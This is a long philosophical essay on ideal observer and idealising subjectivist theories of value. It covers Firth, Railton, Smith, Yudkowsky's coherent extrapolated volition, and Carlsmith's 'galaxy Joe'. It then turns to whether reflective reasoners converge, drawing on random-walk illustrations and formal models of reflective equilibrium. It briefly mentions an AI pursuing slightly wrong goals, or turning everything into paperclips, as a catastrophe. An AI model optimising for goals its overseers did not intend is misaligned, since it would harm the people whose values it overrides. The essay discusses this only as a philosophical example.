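Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture all of them vividly, and has no favourites. Firth accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would be a "partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes this phrase and objects that Firth's observer is so remote from human beings that it is unclear how anyone could learn its reactions, or why they should motivate anyone.

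In Peter Railton's account, the judge of a person's good is a better-informed version of that person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. The informed Lonnie may not be thirsty himself, so Railton asks what he would want the *actual* Lonnie to want.

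Michael Smith's judge is a fully rational version of the person, who has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires more coherent. She too gives advice rather than setting an example. Smith imagines a man who has just lost badly at squash and is so angry that he might hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court while he is this angry.

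In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted a judge to decide what a superintelligent AI should aim at. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not really help him, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends this idea to humankind, whose *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", so far as their wishes then agreed.

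Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and her extrapolated wish *distance*. The distance is short in Fred's case, because he would agree about the box as soon as someone explained. When the distance is long, the present person finds the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would let distant selves forbid things much more readily than demand them. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. He doubts that this is a good reason for people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it probably is a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have.

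More knowledge can also give people new wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a modern computer scientist. The scientist wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, could end up with every cell off. If an education turned the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, it would be odd to say that he had wanted to know this all along.

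These judges would answer different questions about the galaxy-beings. Firth's observer would give a verdict on their world that holds for everyone, provided all ideal observers react alike. Railton's adviser would tell the viewer what is good for *her*, and she may never live there. Smith's would tell her what she has reason to do about their world. Yudkowsky's procedure would determine what present-day humankind would want, so the galaxy-beings' own wishes would count only if extrapolated humans cared about them.

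### Lives that do not fit in one mind

To advise someone about two lives, a fully informed adviser presumably has to know what each is like to live. If Paul is right about transformative experience, she can't learn this from descriptions alone. David Sobel asks how one person could have the experience of every life. An Amish farmer's experience of farming is shaped partly by never having known any other life. An adviser who also remembers being a fighter pilot can't experience farming as he does.

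The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that she would then be a sound judge. She would have to absorb thousands of lifetimes at once, and her reaction might depend more on the shock, or on whichever life she remembered most vividly, than on how good the lives were.

Connie Rosati raises a related problem about personality. People experience a life through their own temperament, so a gregarious adviser and a reserved one would experience life in the same monastery differently. An adviser who keeps one temperament can't fully appreciate lives that suit other people, but one who changes temperament with each life will end up with many verdicts and need a further standpoint from which to compare them. Rosati also asks why anyone should accept advice from a person who has changed so much.

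Galaxy-beings make both problems worse. The viewer's ideal adviser would have to know what it is like to be human, and also what it is like to love the timing of moons as someone who has never been human.

A realist can accept this, because the verdict of a judge who has experienced only some of the lives may still be good evidence of their value, just as a doctor who has never had a disease can still be a good judge of it. It is a bigger problem for an idealising subjectivist. If value depends on what a fully informed self would want, and no single self could be fully informed, her theory doesn't determine what is valuable. She could require only as much information as one mind can hold, but then she has to explain which information may be left out.

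### Why a subjectivist would idealise

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions whether a subjectivist should appeal to an ideal judge at all. People want their watches to work well because the time doesn't depend on what a watch shows. If the time were whatever a watch showed, nobody would need to change the battery. Similarly, a realist wants judges to be calm and well informed because she thinks such judges are more likely to be right about something independent of them. A subjectivist thinks the judge's attitudes make things valuable, so it is unclear why she should prefer one state of the judge to another.

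Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate understanding of what an option would be like. Carlsmith gives an example that fits this reply. Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way. He never wanted to please a robot, so correcting his belief serves a desire he already has.

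But most subjectivists want idealisation to do more than this. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Denny plans to buy a grand piano for $10,000, although he knows that donating the money would save several lives in expectation. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. Neither is mistaken about a fact, so Sobel's reply doesn't explain why what Denny would want if he imagined the lives more vividly, or what a kinder Harriet would want, should override what they want now.

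Ben-Moshe finds a reason in the way people already justify moral judgements. Enoch had considered a similar reply, using the example of someone who praises lifelong solitude without appreciating what it involves. People would not regard that person as a competent judge of its value. Enoch thinks this practice makes the most sense if people are trying to discover something objective, but Ben-Moshe thinks a suitable anti-realist theory can also account for it.

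That theory comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. He argues that people see themselves through the eyes of those around them, and want to *deserve* approval as well as receive it. Suppose a mother praises her son for a drawing his brother made. The boy may enjoy this at first, but he will probably come to want praise only for his own drawings. Later he may notice that his mother praises everything he draws, and look for a judge with no stake. Smith thinks adults continue this process until they imagine an *impartial spectator*, who is well informed and favours nobody. In Ben-Moshe's version, the spectator may at first share the biases of the surrounding society. He then becomes universal as people learn more and stop limiting whose interests count.

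This judge is much more human than Firth's. The argument shows why people might come to want such a judge, but not that her approval *makes* anything good. The boy may well want a neutral judge because he thinks she will see how good the drawing is, which is the reason a realist would give. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that the argument does not conclusively rule out realism.

### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

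Carlsmith had treated idealising subjectivism as his best guess about the nature of value, but came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. One of his worries is about the requirement of full information. A being who met it would need a vastly larger memory than any human's and concepts that no human can form. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy and calls him "galaxy Joe".

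Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world. Patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that seem to be flowing in some strange sense. They are computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe suggests it is "kind of like happiness" and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Joe knows he would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he doesn't know whether that process would let him see something precious or turn him into an alien with human ancestry.

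Joe might settle the matter by insisting that a world without consciousness can't be worth anything, but he wanted an ideal adviser partly because convictions like this one might be mistaken. He could also say that galaxy Joe must be right because he knows more. Carlsmith tests this reply on other creatures, such as a dog called Fido. Someone deciding whether to put Fido down would hardly consult a galaxy-sized mind that had grown out of Fido. If that mind has little authority over what is good for Fido, a defender of galaxy Joe has to explain why humans are different.

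### Insight or mind-hacking

The same doubt can arise about a much smaller change. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Afterwards she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live, but today she regards it as something close to brainwashing. Knowing what effect the book would have doesn't tell her which of these judgements to trust.

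In his other example, people who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine come to regard that time as the highest good. The machine affects the brain in the same kind of way as travel, good food and love, but more strongly. Someone who now cares about things besides pleasure knows that she would change her mind inside it, either by becoming addicted or by learning how good bliss is.

One way to tell insight from manipulation is to ask whether the method would have worked with any message. If an orator could convince his audience of anything, his success is little evidence for what he tells them. But this test rejects some ordinary attachments. People grow attached to whichever town they were raised in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test can also accept suspicious books, such as the egoist novel, which may work only because of what it contains.

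The inhabitants' approval was informative if they would have withheld it had their world been bad. A realist can apply a similar test to the novel by asking whether it would persuade people even if egoism were false. An idealising subjectivist can't use this test, because she thinks whether egoism is right for a reader depends on what the reader's idealised self would value. To know what that self would value, she first has to know whether it has read the novel.

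### Three ways to choose a procedure

To answer questions like this, an idealising subjectivist has to choose one idealisation procedure over others. Carlsmith considers three ways of doing so.

She might look for a *privileged procedure*, which can be justified without appealing to anyone's attitudes. Full information is the most attractive candidate, because someone who has it knows everything there is to learn about the world. But the procedure may suffer from *path dependence*, meaning that its end point depends on the order in which a person meets arguments and experiences. For example, a man may start reading Seneca because he meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics. If he had met someone else that year, he might have come to value other things. Two galaxy Joes might likewise have read the same books in a different order and ended up with very different values.

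Full information also leaves conflicts between values unresolved. If Joe can't work out how to weigh loyalty against fairness from what he knows now, more facts may not help. Reflective equilibrium has the same problem, since somebody must decide how to weigh simple principles against intuitions about cases. Physicists may prefer simple theories because the truth in physics is often simple, but a subjectivist doesn't believe there is an independent truth about value that simplicity could help her find. Any more detailed procedure will contain value judgements of this kind, and Carlsmith doubts that facts about the world can justify them.

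She might instead use her *actual attitudes* and choose the procedure she now favours. But she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, and her preference may depend on something as irrelevant as the weather. It is also unclear why her views about procedures should overrule her other attitudes. Harriet's spite and her wish to be rid of it are both desires, and we need a reason to favour the wish. The most serious problem is that this method makes her present views about procedures infallible. Some people would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and kept them deceived for good, and others would happily stare at a pattern of pixels that rewired them. Most of us would want to say that these people had chosen badly.

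The third method appeals to a person's *idealised attitudes*. It excludes such procedures if these people wouldn't choose them when more idealised. But to find out which procedure a person would choose if idealised, we must already know how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

She could try to escape the circle by accepting any procedure that endorses itself, meaning that a person who had gone through it would choose it again. Carlsmith objects that self-endorsement is "too cheap". Suppose someone brainwashed her into caring only about making paperclips. She would approve of the brainwashing because it led her to devote her life to paperclips. If it had made her care only about stamps, she would approve of it for the same reason. Both procedures pass the test, so she learns almost nothing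 from it about which of them, if either, should have authority over her as she is now.

Adding more checks doesn't give reflection a natural stopping point. Someone might define what is valuable for Joe as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, if another ten copies had approved every step. Joe can then ask why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further group to check the checkers. In real life he would stop when he ran out of time or money, but a definition of value can't appeal to those limits, because it is supposed to describe the ideal.

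### Vague ideals and small steps

A defender can reply that many useful concepts are vague. Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. Carlsmith takes this reply seriously. A person's possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks or to fill the universe with helium. So if she devoted her life to eating bricks, she would be making a mistake by the standards of almost every idealised self she might defer to.

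This preserves much of what subjectivists wanted, but it helps Joe least with close questions, where he most needs help. Suppose that 99 of 100 idealised selves reject brick-eating, while 55 prefer galaxy Joe's lights and 45 prefer the puppies. The first result is clear enough to act on, but imagining a slightly different hundred selves could reverse the second.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Paul Christiano suggests idealising in "little baby steps", with the person at each step endorsing the next. A tired woman fending off a disaster can trust a rested version of herself to think better, and the rested version can decide what to improve after that. He regards this as a useful heuristic rather than a definition of goodness. It soon stops being useful once the most obvious problems are fixed, leaving hard questions about which further changes are best. He adds that even the early steps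 involve value judgements, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

A slow decline can go unnoticed over many small steps, as it could over many conversations between generations. If a woman's concern for animals starts at 80 on a scale of 100, and each version of her accepts a successor whose concern is one point lower, it falls to 20 after sixty steps.

We could let the woman at 80 inspect the result and stop the process. Yudkowsky considers a check of this kind, in which a "Last Judge" looks at the extrapolated outcome and answers yes or no. But he also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, some would have been horrified that slavery was gone. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An early self with a veto can prevent a slow decline, but she may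 also block improvements she hasn't yet learned to recognise.

### Deciding what to value

Carlsmith concludes that people can't discover all their values by working out what an idealised self would want, and must partly decide what to value. He gives the example of a person who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. When she gets full information and asks what she should do, she answers that she should do whatever she would do in exactly this situation. But in this situation she would try to find out what she should do, so she goes in a circle until she makes a choice that isn't an attempt to match some further standard.

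A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend needn't obey that self. If the friend would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, that is a fact about him, and he could respond by rejecting both the Voldemort and the parts of himself that led there. Carlsmith thinks this makes a plausible subjectivism closer to existentialism than to realism.

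He still finds imagined selves useful as advisers. One is a "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how different choices would turn out. He trusts it more because it isn't much cleverer than he is. He then imagines that the ghost can copy itself, invite other people in, try out new kinds of mind under supervision and build a ghost civilization, which eventually reports what it values. He would readily defer to the ghosts at first. As they became harder to understand, he would keep rooting for them but trust their values less, until accepting or rejecting their advice became an act of creation rather than discovery.

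This gives a believable account of how people use such thought experiments, but it weakens what made idealising subjectivism attractive, which was that it allowed people to be wrong about their own values. The more a person's values depend on free choice, the fewer mistakes she can make about them. If Joe's friend decides to embrace the Voldemort, Carlsmith can point out factual errors or conflicts with other things the friend cares about, but little else. He also admits that he has not worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. A realist will take this as a reason to believe in independent values, and can cite the same ghosts as evidence for them.

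### Reflecting alone on a world that others built

Hänni's solitary thinker, who has a low opinion of the galaxy-beings' world after a million years of thought, is another candidate for the viewer's idealised self. If Carlsmith is right, her opinion doesn't settle what the viewer "really" thinks of that world, and today's viewer may accept or reject it as advice. Thinking alone for a million years is only one of many idealisation procedures. The same is true of growing up in that world, as the insider who loves it did, and the viewer may likewise accept or reject the insider's opinion.

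Reflecting alone may also be a poor procedure. Yudkowsky says that nobody should extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions "alone in a padded cell". Real people influence one another, and he thinks some of that influence makes them nicer. Adam Smith's impartial spectator also depends on company, because people learn to see their own conduct from outside by noticing how others react to it. Without those reactions, a person may go on refining the biases she started with.

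These arguments support reflecting with others, but they don't show that the viewer must reflect with the galaxy-beings. Yudkowsky's extrapolated humankind would grow up together and could still look at the galaxy-beings from outside. A defender of engagement must also argue that people who reflect without the inhabitants are likely to miss something about the inhabitants' world. That claim is plausible for practices that people have to learn before they can judge them well, but less plausible for agony.

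A verdict shared by most of the viewer's idealised selves can also mislead her, because the majority depends on which selves she imagines. If she imagines twelve who each reflected alone, they might all find the galaxy-beings' world poor, and their agreement would resemble the near-unanimous rejection of brick-eating. But if she adds twelve who grew up among the inhabitants and all admire the world, the vote is tied. The first twelve agreed partly because they had all been alone. A verdict is more trustworthy if both groups share it, as they might if they learned that some of the beings were in torment.

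Yudkowsky's rule about distance is that he would listen much more readily to a distant self who says no than to one who says yes. He had in mind a warning that people will regret something, so the rule supports the solitary thinker less than it seems to. If she reports that the lights in the lattice are beings in pain, the viewer has a specific claim to investigate and a strong reason to take it seriously. But if she says only that the inhabitants' projects strike her as silly, the rule gives her rejection no extra weight, because she would reject almost any world that way.

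## Whether reflective people would come to agree

If all careful reflection led to the same values, the viewer would not have to choose among her twenty-four idealised selves, because the twelve who thought alone and the twelve who grew up among the galaxy-beings would eventually give her the same answer. Hänni's prediction about solitary thinkers would be false, and nobody would need to engage with the galaxy-beings to judge their world, although doing so might save time.

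*Convergence* means that different reasoners reach the same values after reflection. Those values could still be wrong, just as the people of a medieval town could all conclude, after much discussion, that bad air caused the plague. Someone who hopes to learn from convergence therefore has to ask why people would agree, as well as whether they would.

### Grounds for expecting agreement

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that there is a reason to keep a promise in a particular situation only if all fully rational people would want it kept in that situation. If they would want different things, there would be no such reasons and no moral facts. Smith is fairly hopeful that they would agree, because people who argue about morality in good faith often do. He suspects that many disputes persist because one side has accepted the word of an authority instead of thinking freely.

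Derek Parfit also hoped for agreement. In much of *On What Matters* (2011), he tries to show that followers of Kant, contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon, and rule consequentialists have been "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Once he has revised their theories, all three imply that the same acts are wrong. He also expected that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

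Parfit's revisions are ingenious, but they produce less agreement than the viewer needs. He argues that the principles everyone could rationally choose are those that would make things go best. People can accept this and still disagree about what counts as things going well. For example, a hedonist and an admirer of mathematics might both adopt Parfit's combined theory and still disagree about the beings at the lit grid.

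Disputes that look moral often rest on disagreement about facts. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. Other disputes come from errors in reasoning that people would recognise as soon as someone pointed them out. Better evidence and clearer thinking would remove both kinds of dispute.

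MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help with this. They quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the human brain may be so badly suited to philosophy that even the most celebrated philosophers are barely competent at it. With enough computing power, one person could run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years and starting from a different point.

This is a good reason to expect less disagreement than there is now, though how much less depends on how many disputes rest on mistakes. A careful study might change the mind of a woman who opposes euthanasia because she expects families to put pressure on the old, but it won't if she opposes it because she thinks life is sacred. Nor will a billion simulations that all start from that conviction and never reveal an error in it.

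### Coherent eccentrics

Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain as much as anyone, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows he will hate the agony when it comes. Parfit thought this man was plainly irrational. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Sharon Street argues that his irrationality is much less clear once we fill in his psychology so that all his attitudes fit together.

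Street calls people like him *ideally coherent eccentrics*. Another is a Caligula whose highest aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about suffering and no other desires that conflict with this one, so neither logic nor more information gives him a reason to stop. Smith has to reply that this Caligula isn't fully rational. But then being rational must involve more than being consistent and well informed, and Smith needs to say what else.

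A defender of convergence can point out that nobody has ever met such a person. Real tyrants usually want admiration as well as victims, and they believe many false things about both. The eccentrics are therefore a stronger objection to the claim that all *possible* reasoners would agree than to the claim that most humans would. But the viewer is interested in beings who may be very unlike humans. Street also draws on Darwin's remark that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it their sacred duty to kill their brothers. It is hard to see why further reflection would have to make such people reject that duty.

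In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether ordinary humans are eccentrics to one another. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that a future shaped by powerful optimisation for slightly wrong values might contain almost nothing of worth. If its designers left out boredom, for example, its inhabitants might replay one perfect experience for ever. Yudkowsky uses this claim to explain why an AI with slightly wrong goals would be so dangerous, but Carlsmith points out that the argument is not restricted to AIs.

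Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one in which people enjoy pleasant illusions. If they still thought so after reflection, they would be a disaster by Yudkowsky's standard, much like a machine that turned everything into paperclips. Classical and negative utilitarians often think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But if they took their views to the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer that nothing existed.

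Carlsmith also quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the familiar stations and then split towards opposite ends of the region. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who care most about rules all say it is good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor. They developed their systems partly to fit cases like these, so their agreement isn't surprising. The galaxy-beings' world is far outside the range of cases on which the systems agree.

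Carlsmith calls the claim that reflective humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", but he doesn't conclude that they would diverge. He also points out that if every small difference in values ruins everything, a woman can't trust other people or even her own future self, who may have read a different book or fallen in love. This consequence is absurd enough to cast doubt on the premise.

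People who would design very different ideal worlds can still agree that a particular world is much better than nothing. Small differences in values matter most when one person rearranges the whole universe to suit herself, but a viewer only wants to know whether a world is any good. Carlsmith, for example, dislikes pleasant illusions but would much rather have a universe full of them than one full of paperclips.

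### Why present agreement is weak evidence

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They give several reasons to doubt the optimistic argument that humanity is already close because people with very different outlooks all value health, wealth and autonomy.

Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so a hedonist and someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants will both advise a sick woman to see a doctor. But if they could redesign her life completely, the hedonist might choose constant bliss in which she had hardly any preferences. The other adviser might think this life lacked nearly everything that had made her old one good for her.

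People also have strong incentives to conform, because someone with very unusual moral views may lose friends and trading partners. They have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to two walkers who leave the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction. The walkers will still be close together, but that is almost no evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles.

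MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as at least partly a random walk through a space of possible views. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

Two people start at the same point on a line representing a range of values. At each step, each meets an argument or experience that moves her one unit left or right, at random and independently of the other. After 100 steps, they are typically about 14 units apart. After 10,000 steps, they are typically about 141 units apart, and each is typically 100 units from where she began. ("Typically" here means the root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large distances.)

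Now suppose that the two talk, and that each also moves 5% of the gap towards the other at every step.

1. The two moves together close 10% of the gap, so 90% of it remains before the next random steps.
2. The random steps add 2 to the variance of the gap, which is its average squared size. The variance settles at the value v for which v = 0.81v + 2, or about 10.5. The typical gap is the square root of this, about 3.
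3. The moves towards each other cancel out at the midpoint, so talking does nothing to hold the midpoint in place. Random steps add 0.5 to its variance each time, which makes 5,000 after 10,000 steps, and the square root of 5,000 is about 71.

So the two end up agreeing closely, but on values that are typically 71 units from where they started. Their conversation makes their values more alike but doesn't steer them towards any particular values.

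To see what difference a correct answer might make, suppose that one exists and that both people happen to start there. In some versions of the story, good arguments also move each person 1% of the way back towards it at every step.

| What influences them, besides chance | Typical gap between them | Each one's typical distance from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 141 | 100 |
| Talking to each other | 3 | 71 |
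| Good arguments | 10 | 7 |
| Both | 3 | 5 |

The people who only talk agree more closely than those who think separately with good arguments, but they are about ten times as far from the correct answer. Close agreement is therefore a poor sign of accuracy when people have been influencing one another. Agreement among people with no contact is much better evidence, unless something else, such as a shared upbringing, has pushed them all the same way.

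Engagement can still make judgments somewhat more accurate. When good arguments also influence two people, talking reduces each one's typical error from 7 to 5, because their random errors partly cancel out. But a viewer who spent a million years with the galaxy-beings would probably come to agree with them whether or not they were right. The insider who loves their world may have come to love it in the same way.

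### Agreement over time

Optimists can also appeal to history. The World Values Survey has found that societies tend to move towards secular values and self-expression as they industrialise and then come to depend more on knowledge. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that the global shift towards liberal values is best explained by people discovering independent moral truths through intuition. In *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019), Hopster replies that antirealists can explain the historical data better.

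Huemer thinks societies became more liberal because good arguments or intuitions led them towards a correct answer, while his opponents can attribute the change to trade and economic pressure. The most useful evidence would come from societies that became liberal without influence from liberal ones, whether through contact, trade or pressure, but few modern societies have been isolated enough to provide it.

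The direction of the change is open to dispute too. A total utilitarian can welcome the end of slavery and still doubt that values have improved overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how a total utilitarian might see the last two centuries. Families have become much smaller, so a great many people who could have enjoyed life have never existed. If women in the United States had continued to have at least four children on average, the country would now have more than a billion people. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year.

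Values may not even be converging. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), in which Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev report that the gap in values between Western countries and the rest of the world has grown over the last forty years. It has grown most on emancipative values, which concern, for example, whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are ever justifiable. Support for these values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not vetted the study, and they note that the result may depend on which values researchers measure and how they weight them.

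Surveys of this kind are only weak evidence of what people would value after ideal reflection. They record what people say now, when few have had the time, information or safety to think much about their answers. A woman who tells an interviewer that divorce is wrong may be reporting her considered view or protecting herself from her neighbours. If values are diverging, that is a good reason not to extrapolate a trend towards worldwide agreement, but it doesn't show that the same people would disagree after a thousand years of careful thought.

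### Simulated reasoners

Some philosophers have tried to study reflection itself by simulating it. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of reflective equilibrium. A simulated reasoner has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory that is meant to systematise them. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

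score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a theory with few principles implies many sentences, and faithfulness is higher when the current commitments stay close to the original ones. Their weights, a, s and f, add up to 1. To improve the score, the reasoner changes its theory, then its commitments, and repeats these steps until neither changes. According to DebateLab@KIT's summary of *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, every such process must eventually stop.

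Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with three verdicts. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. Another bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. A simple principle says that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. It supports the verdicts about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the reasoner adopts the principle and gives up the verdict about diverting the trolley. A reasoner who gives more weight to faithfulness might keep all three verdicts and look for another principle.

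Freivogel used these weights to study whether different reasoners would converge. He randomly generated 13,000 networks of arguments, each built on seven sentences, and gave each network two different sets of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 set-ups. He also tested 30 networks with every possible starting position except the empty one. A reasoner can accept, reject or ignore each sentence, so each network has 3^7 − 1 = 2,186 such positions, which makes 65,580 set-ups.

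The reasoners did not always reach the same equilibrium. Even two that start with the same commitments can reach different ones, because several changes sometimes score equally well and the program then picks one at random. But Freivogel found that the process increased agreement overall. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view.

This is encouraging for people who already share a lot. Freivogel's paired reasoners consider the same sentences, accept the same inferences and give simplicity the same weight. The viewer and a galaxy-being might share none of these. Freivogel's reasoners never talk to each other, so their increased agreement can't come from conformity.

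In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model reasoners who consider cases one at a time, as people do. When a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, a reasoner can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or become more tolerant of exceptions to it. Two people who have agreed about everything so far might respond differently to the next conflict and end up with very different views, even though both have followed the method of reflective equilibrium correctly.

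Baumgaertner and Lassiter guaranteed that each reasoner would reach an equilibrium, but still found it surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. Giving the reasoners the same intuitions, starting principles or strategies for handling conflicts limited their divergence, but even extensive support like this didn't always prevent it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that when real communities agree, interaction between their members has probably helped.

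These results are compatible with Freivogel's, since reasoners can agree more than they did at the start and still reach many different equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also warn against comparing models of this kind directly, because of how much they differ. Even small changes to a model may matter. Freivogel and Cacean (*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, 2024) tested the original model and three variants and found that the best choice depends on the context.

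If Baumgaertner and Lassiter are right about real communities, much human agreement may resemble that of the two people in the table who only talk. But people in real conversations also exchange arguments and evidence, which neither the random walk nor these simulations represent well. A neighbour who explains why a principle has terrible consequences pulls her listener towards her opinion, but she also gives the listener a reason to reject the principle.

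### Experiments with real people

In a study published in 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman showed moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and to other people. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so a temporary influence on a verdict about one case had spread to their moral theory. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar effects in a 2015 follow-up, even when they encouraged the philosophers to reflect before answering.

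Given these findings, training alone probably doesn't protect people from path dependence. But a philosopher who learns about order effects can reconsider the cases in the opposite order, and an ideal reasoner would have time to try every order. Lifelong influences are harder to correct. Someone who grew up with one set of heroes can't grow up again with another and then compare the results from a neutral position.

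In *A single counterexample leads to moral belief revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel found that participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle at first, but endorsed it less strongly after considering a dilemma in which most people think it would be wrong to follow it. The change lasted for several hours.

Supporters of convergence can find this encouraging, because the participants revised a principle that conflicted with a firm judgement, as reflective equilibrium requires. Sceptics can reply that a single example had a large effect, and that people who first met a different one, such as a case in which obeying a rule leads to a massacre, might have become more utilitarian instead. A change that lasts for hours is also weak evidence of what people would believe after a million years, in which each person would meet both examples many times.

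### A dilemma for realists and antirealists

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence is a dilemma. The first possibility is that moral realism is true. People might then come to share the correct moral beliefs, but the truth need not resemble anything they already want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most people to find it very weird, and they doubt that people would act on it.

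Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs necessarily motivate people. *Internalists* think nobody can sincerely believe she ought to give away most of her money without feeling some pull to do so. If internalists are right, people who like their money have a reason to avoid looking into whether they ought to give it away. *Externalists* think someone could believe she ought to and feel no pull. On either view, people could fail to pursue what is best even though careful thought would show them what it is.

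A man choosing a birthday present for his wife may suspect that after countless years of reflection he could no longer justify favouring her over a stranger. He will probably buy the present anyway. His more reflective self could try to explain its reasoning, but he may not be able to follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such an explanation to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

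MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people will become much more altruistic once they are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would bring in around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

This side of the dilemma is mostly about what people will do, so it is less of a problem for someone who only wants to judge a world. If realism is true and reflection reliably finds the truth, the viewer and the galaxy-beings would eventually agree about how good their world is, even if none of them were moved to improve it. But realism alone doesn't settle whether reflection would find the truth.

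Now suppose moral realism is false. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if the speaker prefers it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everyone came to share the speaker's present preferences, including her special concern that she not starve. Idealising subjectivists appeal instead to the preferences people would have after reflection, but if people choose their own ways of reflecting, they have little reason to expect the same result.

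Some readers of a draft replied that after reflection they would want other people, especially people like them, to get what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would help. But they compare the readers' confidence to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends for ever, when both children will change too much for either to be sure.

### Free parameters

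MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even two people who had become classical utilitarians would fail to converge. Both would agree that the best world contains the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, but they would still have to decide what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call open choices like these *free parameters*. Parfit noticed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, hearing music, solving a puzzle, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no obvious quality in common. If so, two utilitarians could agree about every fact and still measure happiness differently.

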